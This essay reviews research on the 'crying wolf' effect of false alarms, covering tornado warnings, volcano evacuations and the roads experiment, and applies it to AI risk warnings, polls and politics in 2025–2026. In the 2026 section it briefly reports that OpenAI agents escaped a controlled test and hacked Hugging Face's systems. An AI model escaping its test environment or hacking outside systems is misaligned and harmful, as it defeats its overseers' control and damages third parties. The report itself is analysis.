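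Barnes and colleagues doubted that false alarms make people less willing to respond, and also objected to how the Weather Service counted false alarms. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm, just as it would if there had been no tornado. They wanted to count close calls separately and give forecasters some credit for them. This would be fairer to forecasters and may better match how residents judge warnings, since someone who watches a tornado cross the next county is unlikely to think the warning was foolish.

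Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and one of them said of the forecasters that "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about". About 7% thought of siren tests and equipment faults, and 2% said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

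The same failed warning can look like an honest mistake to some people and like carelessness or a lie to others. People also count some alerts as false alarms even though they were never predictions. Donner and colleagues found in 2012 that residents of the southern United States counted tornado watches as false alarms when no visible tornado followed. A watch means only that the weather could produce a tornado, so it can be correct on a day without one.

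### Deaths, trust and taking shelter

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other differences, such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had, they found that tornadoes did more harm in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the gap between an average area and one with a higher share than five out of six others, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

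This is a large effect on an outcome that matters much more than survey answers. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so they had to infer that people had ignored them. Places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also be more dangerous in other ways, and statistical adjustment can remove only measured differences.

The two economists estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms, or by issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had since begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They raised fewer false alarms as a result, but they missed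 more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms, though his earlier estimate suggests that the change would have left casualties about the same.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, tried to trace how forecasters' errors might lead people to respond less to warnings. In a large regional survey, people who thought the warnings less accurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves if warned. They compared the answers with official records and found that people's opinions of the warnings partly reflected how accurate the warnings had been where they lived.

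Both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust, so a forecaster can't protect her reputation just by keeping quiet. But the survey used a hypothetical warning, and people who already distrusted a government agency may have judged its forecasts more harshly, which would produce the same connection between trust and perceived accuracy.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned people in 17 places within about a month of a real tornado or tornado warning and asked what they had done. They then compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that somebody had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, were about 39% lower. For any protective action, this means that if half the residents acted in one county, about 45% would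 act in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

Yet the residents did not seem to know how many false alarms there had been. When Trainor and colleagues asked them to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 (never) to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings had been false. After controlling for other factors, the official false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict who took action. People who trusted their local forecasters gave lower ratings, so the ratings may have reflected trust as much as memory of past false alarms.

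Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of the tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, but the actual figure for their counties averaged about 87%. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. Respondents' estimates barely correlated with the official figures.

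In these surveys, the official false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. But people who believed that more warnings were false alarms were more likely to say they had acted, the opposite of what happens in the fable. Each additional ten percentage points in a person's estimate was associated with about 8% higher odds of having acted. People who thought warnings were more accurate were also more likely to have acted. The two opinions were almost unrelated, although a high rate of false alarms would seem to rule out great accuracy.

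Lim and colleagues also asked people how false alarms affected them. About 58% agreed that after a false alarm they were more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44% agreed that they were more critical of later warnings, so some must have agreed with both. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. When asked why they had not acted on a real warning, 459 people said they had not believed it was accurate, and 868 said a previous experience had shown them they were not in danger. Some of those experiences were probably false alarms, even if the respondents would not have called them that.

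### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different measures of false alarms and different measures of how people responded.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Weaker response with more false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official records | Deaths and injuries | Yes, if casualties reflect ignored warnings |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated intention | Yes, through lower trust |
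| Trainor and colleagues | Official records | Action reported within about a month | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action reported within about a month | No clear connection |
| Lim and colleagues | Official records | Remembered action | No clear connection |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Remembered action | No, a stronger response |

People's beliefs about false alarms are a poor guide to how many there were. The Weather Service does not announce afterwards that a warning was false, so residents have to judge from the storms they remember and their opinion of the forecasters. Someone who goes to the basement at every warning may also notice more false alarms than a neighbour who sleeps through them. This could explain why people who perceived more false alarms in the surveys by Lim and colleagues were also more likely to have taken shelter. But Jauernic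 and Van Den Broeke found in 2017 that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

What people say they would do is also weak evidence, because it is easy to tell a researcher that you will listen carefully next time. Trainor and colleagues came closest to observing behaviour because they called people soon after the event, but they also relied on what people told them.

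A county's record is also a poor guide to what any one resident experienced, since that person may have been away or may live 30 miles from where the storms passed. Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people but had no more than 17 county ratios, so one or two unusual counties could have produced much of their result. They also included the year of the event in the ratio, so the Denver false alarm they asked about helped raise Denver's ratio. People there may have stayed where they were simply because the weather did not look very threatening. Only 11% of the telephone numbers led to an interview, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the local population.

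Lim and colleagues had a much larger sample, but most of their counties had very high false-alarm ratios. A resident is unlikely to notice whether 85% or 95% of warnings are false. If the crying-wolf effect occurs mostly at lower ratios, their surveys would have missed it.

Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found that false alarms made little difference to whether people responded the next time. But researchers who studied the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, thought frequent false alarms had made residents slow to take shelter. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) is too confident about the tornado studies in stating that research has shown warnings with high false alarm ratios become less effective at triggering early action over time. Casualty data and the telephone interviews make a moderate effect more likely than none, but nobody has tracked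 whether the same residents change their behaviour over a series of false alarms and accurate warnings.

### Officials who fear a false alarm

Most people can respond to a tornado warning by spending a few minutes in a basement. Evacuating a town is much more expensive, and the official who orders it may lose their job if nothing happens.

In the summer of 1976, the volcano La Soufrière on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe began to emit steam and ash. Scientists argued in public about whether magma was rising and a much larger eruption would follow. In August the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people, many of them for months, but the large eruption never came.

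The volcano Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia had been restless for about a year when, in October 1985, scientists produced a map showing that mudflows could reach the town of Armero. The authorities did not evacuate it. On 13 November an eruption melted part of the summit ice, and the mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in Armero. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded in 1990 that the government had been unwilling to accept the economic or political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm.

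These officials were afraid of ordering an evacuation of Armero that would prove unnecessary. Their hesitation did not come from an earlier false alarm that had made them distrust the scientists. Fear of being blamed for a false alarm can therefore lead officials to miss a real event, even when they still trust the warnings. The managers in Quiggin's account of Y2K had the opposite incentive, and spent too much. Whether officials respond too weakly or too strongly to a warning depends partly on which mistake would hurt them more.

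For volcanoes, false alarms often seem worth their cost. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested a computer model on past measurements from five volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption therefore costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. For Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, they calculated that acting on the model's warnings would have reduced losses by about 90%, even with 40 false alarms for a single eruption.

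Those savings depend on people obeying the warnings. At Ontake, the authorities would have had to close the trails repeatedly within about two years, and hikers would have had to stay away from the summit on the day it erupted. Ardid and colleagues recommend lower thresholds only if officials can handle the extra alerts without losing the public's trust. If the crying-wolf effect is strong, that condition will be hardest to meet at the volcanoes where the model raises the most false alarms.

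### Does one person's mistake damage another's credibility?

Tornado research provides very little evidence about spillover, where a false alarm also discredits forecasters who didn't issue it, because a single agency issues all official warnings in the United States. The alarm experiments have a similar limitation, since participants usually judge one machine at a time.

People may not keep track of who made which mistake. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, some respondents described a forecaster who had been wrong, some a member of the public who thought he had seen a tornado, and others a siren that somebody had set off by accident. If residents remember all of these as "false alarms", forecasters may lose trust when someone else sets off a siren by accident. But the researchers asked only for a definition, so their survey can't show that this happens.

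Researchers could test Toner's worry directly by telling people about one expert's failed prediction and then measuring their trust in another expert who had disagreed with it. That trust might fall because of the first expert's mistake, or it might rise because the second expert now looks more sensible. None of the tornado surveys or alarm experiments described here tested this, so the worry about spillover in AI is based on plausible reasoning, not measurements.

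### How far the comparison with AI goes

In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average respondent's county had received 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a tornado had followed perhaps one or two of them. Residents get some practice with warnings, and the occasional tornado reminds them why the warnings exist. Nobody has had practice with an AI catastrophe, and proof that a warning of human extinction was correct would come too late to restore trust in the forecaster. If a famous date such as 2027 passes quietly, the public will be more like Breznitz's volunteers after their cancelled shock. His results suggest that many people will be less afraid the next time. Unlike his volunteers, though, the public will have other evidence to consider, because they can see how capable AI has become.

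Some failed AI forecasts may come to seem something like close calls. In 2028, people may feel that they narrowly avoided a disaster, or they may decide that there was never any danger. A tornado in the next county is plainly what forecasters warned about. But people who disagree about whether capable AI is dangerous will also disagree about whether they have seen a close call.

People in the southeastern United States believed there had been far fewer false tornado alarms than there were. With AI, people seem to overestimate the number of false alarms, since critics complain of many failed prophecies of catastrophe but usually cite none whose date has passed. A false tornado alarm passes without any announcement, while newspapers reported Kokotajlo's change of dates in January 2026 and will certainly return to the subject when 2027 ends. People who trust forecasters have been found to perceive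 fewer false alarms, so those who already dislike the people warning about AI may remember more failures than there were. Distrust could therefore be a cause of the bad reputation as well as a result of it.

The relief people feel after a false tornado alarm may not carry over to AI either. They have lost a few minutes, and their house is still standing. A government that had restricted AI for several years would have given up much more, and nobody could easily prove that the danger had been real. Its position would be closer to that of the authorities in Guadeloupe. Governments and companies would have to take most of the serious precautions against AI, so the volcano cases are probably a better guide to what might go wrong than household surveys, even though there are only two.

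AI warnings also look much further ahead than tornado warnings. Black and Ashley (2011) report that longer notice of a tornado reduces casualties only up to about 15 minutes, and that deaths beyond that point were higher than with no warning. One possible reason is that people who see no tornado soon after a warning decide it was a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. The 15 minutes can't be scaled up to decades. But if people can lose patience before a tornado warning expires, a forecaster who says AI may become catastrophic within ten years should expect many listeners to call it a false alarm long before the ten years are over.

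## Have missed forecasts made AI warnings easier to dismiss?

Nobody has run an experiment on how people treat AI warnings after an earlier one fails, but the events of 2025 and 2026 are a rough test. In August 2025 a long-awaited AI model disappointed its users, and White House officials said that the people warning about AI had been wrong. A year later, AI researchers and executives gave some of the most alarming warnings yet. If the disappointment had badly damaged the credibility of AI warnings, the public and politicians would probably have ignored these new ones.

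### What officials said about GPT-5

Many people had hoped that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport recalls that GPT-5 seemed "just fine", and that within days more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to get the previous model back.

David Sacks posted his assessment on 9 August, two days after the release, and the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed it in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that the "doomers" had expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he said, the leading models were getting similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he was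 pleased that five American companies were competing hard and none had a monopoly, but he admitted that this could change.

He had a point about competition, because the race in 2025 was closer than *AI 2027* had predicted. But the scenario's runaway progress begins in 2027, so a close race in 2025 couldn't rule it out. A close race isn't evidence that AI is safe, either. Many people who fear a catastrophe think competition makes it more likely, because a company that stops to fix a problem may fall behind.

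Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, objected that almost nobody's median date for AGI had been 2025 or earlier. He compared such claims to hearing in 1906 that a war between great powers was becoming more likely, then announcing in 1911 that the danger was over. Mowshowitz chose a warning that came true, and he could as easily have found one that didn't. But he is right about the timing, because the dates in the best-known recent forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, were still more than a year away when Krishnan wrote.

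Marcus made a similar argument to a wider public in a New York Times essay about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence. He wrote that, after GPT-5, governments had to rethink policies built on inflated expectations. Mowshowitz pointed out that Marcus himself thought AGI was about 8 to 15 years away, or roughly 2033 to 2040. The essay did not mention this, so its readers could easily have decided that AGI was a fantasy.

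### Did the disappointment change policy?

That month, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the launch would make preparing for advanced AI seem less urgent to policymakers, although GPT-5's result on METR's time horizons fitted the existing trend. The LessWrong essay *GPT-5* also warned that the launch could mislead Washington about the pace of progress and lead to very poor decisions.

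But the Trump administration had chosen its policy before GPT-5 launched. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI to 23 January 2025, more than six months before the launch. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, two weeks before the launch, and Trump called for federal rules that would override state AI laws in his speech announcing the plan.

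Two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, one before GPT-5's launch and one after, allow a crude comparison. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. The second attempt failed in December, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). If GPT-5 had persuaded Congress that there was little to fear from AI, the second attempt should have been easier. This is weak evidence about what lawmakers thought of AGI, though, since they had other reasons to protect state laws.

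Krishnan's wording also suggests that he held his position before GPT-5 came out. He called talk of imminent AGI distracting and harmful as well as wrong, and the first two complaints don't depend on how good GPT-5 was. In December 2025, after Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, Krishnan wrote that "timelines keep expanding". He and Sacks seem to have used these events as a new argument for what they already wanted to do. That argument may still convince undecided colleagues and make a policy harder to reverse, but it can't have caused decisions that the White House made before August.

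Not all journalists agreed with Sacks. Two weeks after the launch, The Atlantic published *the ai doomers are getting doomier* with a subtitle describing the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss". The mood had cooled by December, when MIT Technology Review ran Lovely's interviews in a package of stories called Hype Correction. His article, excerpted in Obsolete, begins "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." It also contains Toner's prediction of a loss of credibility.

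### What would a collapse in AI investment do?

A collapse in AI investment could damage the credibility of AI warnings more than one disappointing product would. Both the people who sell AI and the people who fear it have told the public that it will become enormously powerful. Prospect notes that this makes the two groups harder to tell apart than one might think. If investors lost a fortune because AI earned less than they expected, many people would conclude that both the technology and its dangers had been oversold.

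When reporters asked Altman whether investors were too excited about AI, he said yes, and that somebody would lose "a phenomenal amount of money". Mowshowitz quotes an investor named Kupperman, who calculated that AI companies charging Netflix's prices would need about 3.69 billion paying customers to make a normal profit on their data centres. A critic replied that the calculation left out business customers, who already pay for AI.

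A crash in AI share prices would be a poor reason to stop worrying about AI. Investors can lose money on a technology that works, as they did on railways in the 1840s and internet companies in 2000, because competition drives down prices or profits come too late. In an online argument about AI valuations, one sceptic said he had read every analyst's report he could find, and that the analysts expected better office software, customer service and online shopping but did not treat AGI as a serious possibility. If he is right, even a halving of AI share prices would not be evidence for or against AGI.

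A crash should change some forecasts, however. Companies would have less money for computing power, so forecasters whose dates depend on rapid growth in computing should move them later. A crash would not change what an AI of a given ability could do. The reaction to GPT-5 did not test any of this because, as Mowshowitz observed, AI share prices didn't fall.

### The alarm of 2026

The next wave of warnings followed a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. At the end of that month, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that nearly 1,400 people signed it, including Amodei. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August,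 according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought Anthropic understood the danger but felt locked in a race. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reprints most of his thread, in which he also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making AI more capable.

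Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as adding that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence emerging when AI began to improve itself. Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk supported him.

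Coxon's thread got more than 100 million views within days, and politicians from both parties responded. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate were now backing the same bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

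Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, found Coxon's thread "highly concerning". He says in International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* that it reminded him of asking Musk a year earlier how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk answered 10% to 20%. Cruz seems to have treated that answer as support for Coxon, even though Musk had wrongly predicted when AI would become smarter than any human. A crying-wolf effect would have made Cruz take Coxon's warning less seriously because nothing had come of Musk's.

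Hubinger's estimate also had a precedent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in February 2024 that Amodei, a far better-known figure, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. His estimate caused much less alarm than Hubinger's did two and a half years later. If each year without the predicted emergency had made people less willing to listen, Hubinger's warning should have caused less alarm than Amodei's.

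### Congress and the White House

Politicians were much quicker to express concern than to act. On 15 September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, but the House left anyway and did not return until November.

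Trump rejected a ban on superintelligence because he wanted America to lead the race. Later in September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord as voluntary and based largely on measures such as safety audits, and says Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

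Neither Trump's reason nor the one KSL hears most often, that regulation would mean surrendering to China, has anything to do with failed forecasts. A politician could fully believe Hubinger's warning and still oppose a slowdown for either reason, so the lack of a law doesn't show that Congress disbelieved the warnings.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters gave the party a mandate to deal with AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. These results are poor evidence about fear of extinction, because the poll asked about AI and data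 centres together, and many people dislike data centres for their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills.

House Republicans hoped to pass a lighter bill before losing control in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give a federal centre for AI standards $100 million a year to develop and test safety rules.

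The warnings continued into the winter. On 30 November, Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Others in the industry immediately attacked the proposal. Two days later, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and demanded a pause. In early December, no federal law yet regulated advanced AI.

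### How critics used the past

Several critics answered the alarm of 2026 by pointing to earlier predictions, and some also suspected that the people giving the warnings hoped to profit from them. These are separate grounds for doubt. Being wrong often may be a sign of poor judgement, even in an honest person. A perfect record wouldn't remove the second doubt, because someone who profits from a warning might give it whether or not it was true.

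The science writer Philip Ball, who also wrote the Prospect article, distinguishes being wrong from being insincere. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) ran under a subheading saying that most of the AI industry's predictions had been wrong, but in it Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. His examples are mostly optimistic predictions, such as a forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade and, in Prospect, early researchers' expectation of human-like machines within a couple of decades. These examples are reasons to doubt what people in AI say about its future abilities, but none of them is a failed warning of catastrophe.

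Ball's stronger objection is that no one asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that an estimate without reasons deserves little weight, even if every earlier forecast had been correct.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects a century of predictions that civilisation was about to end. Hans Morgenthau, also a political scientist, wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it, but the Cold War ended peacefully. Mueller thinks AI alarmists have been more careful than Morgenthau, because someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim to have been 90% right if humanity is still here in ten years.

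Mueller's examples show that clever people often exaggerate danger, which is a good reason to start with a low estimate for a new one. They are weaker evidence about AI in particular, since Morgenthau knew nothing about it. Some of the older fears were also partly justified. Palladium, equally sceptical of such predictions, grants that people who feared the bombing of cities after the First World War were roughly right about the Second, although they overestimated its strategic effects. The same fears helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. Mueller quotes an editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, and people are unlikely to decide that unless somebody warns them.

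In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) makes the accusation most directly. He says that the industry has announced mass unemployment, unimaginable risks and loss of control for years, and that "none of that has come to pass". He also lists Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's prediction of a man on Mars. These were promises about products and projects, not warnings. Jones was also writing three months after OpenAI's agents escaped their test, which was at least a small loss of control.

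Jones sees the failed forecasts as part of a sales technique he calls "criti-hype", in which companies exaggerate their products' dangers to make them sound powerful. He wonders whether each new prediction of catastrophe means that a company is about to sell shares. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned. But Coxon had left the company and denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and Amodei's six-week delay probably did Anthropic some harm. A legal speed limit, on the other hand, would also slow Anthropic's rivals. The AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint without assuming that anyone is cynical. It says that people who talk about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone, whatever they intended.

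Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and her book contrasts two sets of them. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a group of 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by the end of this century. She thinks they disagree so much "because we are clueless". The two groups answered different questions about different periods, but the gap is still too large to justify much confidence in either figure, or in the risk being zero.

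| Critic | Cites past errors? | Suspects a commercial motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Yes, mostly the industry's optimistic forecasts | Not in Coxon or Hubinger, but thinks alarm can work as salesmanship |
| Mueller | Yes, warnings about war and other dangers | Makes no such claim |
| Jones | Yes, mostly promises about products | Yes |
| Véliz | No, cites disagreement among forecasts | In some cases, at least in part |

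These critics have written about past errors, but they still care about AI's harms. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms. Jones also wants regulation, and calls the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons serious. He complains that exaggeration makes such risks harder to take seriously.

### What Americans told pollsters

If missed forecasts had made the public dismiss AI warnings, fewer people should say they fear AI. Most of the relevant polls asked their questions only once. The table paraphrases the questions.

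| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Ipsos for Reuters, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Is AI having a good or bad effect on society? | 39% bad, 11% good |
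| Ipsos for Reuters, September 2026 | The same 1,277 | Would it be good or bad to slow AI development? | 55% good, 13% bad |

The YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) took place two months after GPT-5 came out. More than half of Americans still thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, so disappointment with the model had not persuaded most of them that the danger was imaginary. We don't know whether the figure was higher before the release.

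That 53% is hard to compare with the 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, which adds up the three answers in the Politico poll, because somebody who sees a moderate risk may not think the event is likely. Without the "moderate" group, the total falls to 37%. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that people in the Politico poll also favoured pausing AI development by 48% to 31%.

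Ipsos did repeat a question about AI's effect on society. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Ipsos began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about four points. An Associated Press poll found a larger rise in a different worry over a longer period, with about two thirds of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

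None of these results measures trust in the researchers who give the warnings. The closest figure is from the Ipsos poll, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Distrust of companies could make people take warnings about their products more seriously, or it could make them suspect that the warnings are advertisements, as Jones does.

People can also believe a warning without changing how they live. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles questions what role such a belief plays if people fear for the species and then ask a chatbot to write an email. But one person who gives up chatbots is no safer for it. Support for a slowdown is a better test, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

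### Why 2026 was not a clean test

The response to Coxon is evidence against a strong crying-wolf effect, but it can't rule out a weaker one. The Hugging Face attack had given people a recent example of AI doing something dangerous, and the models had become much more capable since GPT-5. Coxon had also worked at both of the leading companies. Any of these could have made people listen, even if earlier missed forecasts had made the warnings somewhat less credible. Perhaps Congress would have passed a law if those forecasts had been more accurate.

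Also, no AI warning had failed as clearly as the shepherd boy's false alarms. GPT-5 was a disappointing product, and Kokotajlo had moved his dates, but in neither case had a predicted catastrophe failed to arrive. The events of 2026 therefore show how people respond to a disappointment about AI's abilities. They may respond differently if the date of a famous doomsday prediction passes without a catastrophe.

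Different groups may also react differently. The White House officials who cited GPT-5 already opposed strict regulation, so they had little trust in the warnings to lose. Most of the public probably never knew Kokotajlo's median date, so they can't hold a change in it against him. Technical experts are the most likely to remember who predicted what, but they can also see the newest models for themselves. Many of the employees who signed the July letter must have done so knowing that forecasters had pushed their dates back during 2025.

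Coxon's warning will allow a clearer test because it includes a date. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he says that the world is on track for scenarios in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That means the end of 2027, the same year as in *AI 2027*. Some news reports have misstated the warnings. The Irish Times changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to the earlier, more exact date of 2030, and KSL reported his estimate as under 10% instead of over 10%. If no emergency has occurred by the start of 2028, YouGov, Public First and Ipsos could repeat their 2026 questions word for word and add one about trust in the researchers who gave the warnings.

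## Does a probability protect a forecaster better than a date?

Coxon said things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he did not say how likely he thought this was. If he had said 20%, a listener who followed the updating formula would trust him only slightly less after a quiet 2027. But real listeners may forget the number or never hear it. Psychologists have tested how people respond to numbers in forecasts of ice, tornadoes, lava and share prices. None of these experiments compared a date with a probability for the same event, so they provide only indirect evidence.

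### Salting the roads

Roulston and Smith's model suggested that a forecaster whose listeners are tired of false alarms should wait for stronger evidence before warning them. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared this with the simpler remedy of keeping the warning and adding the probability. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in detail.

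Students at the University of Washington each managed a town's roads for 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Every student saw a temperature forecast. Most also got a computer's advice on whether to salt, and about half of those also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students, after excluding 34 who had salted every night or did not seem to take the task seriously.

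The computer used one of four thresholds for each student. With a higher threshold, it gave fewer false alarms but missed more of the 18 freezing nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 |

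Students trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust rose from 2.33 at the lowest threshold to 2.76 at the highest. Students made their worst decisions when the computer advised salting almost every night. But for students who saw no probabilities, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change their trust, how closely they followed the advice or how well they decided.

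Adding the probability worked better. Among students whose computer used the 20% threshold, those who saw the probability followed the advice more closely. Their choices had an average expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for students who had the advice alone. A perfect player would have averaged $920, so seeing the probability closed nearly half of the gap. These students also reported more trust (2.83 against 2.42), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across all four thresholds, the gain in trust was smaller, from 2.49 to 2.74, but significant. Trust was still fairly low, with no group's average reaching the middle of the scale.

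In an earlier version of the task, students followed the computer's advice for an average of only three nights before giving up on it. A student who knows that the chance of freezing is 25% has less reason to feel cheated when the roads stay clear. Similarly, in another laboratory game about costly precautions, recommendations to act that came without a probability lost their effect after false alarms, while combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the advantages of both.

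The road experiment tested only false alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, so it is weak evidence about warnings that are usually right. The students also had 60 nights to learn what the numbers meant.

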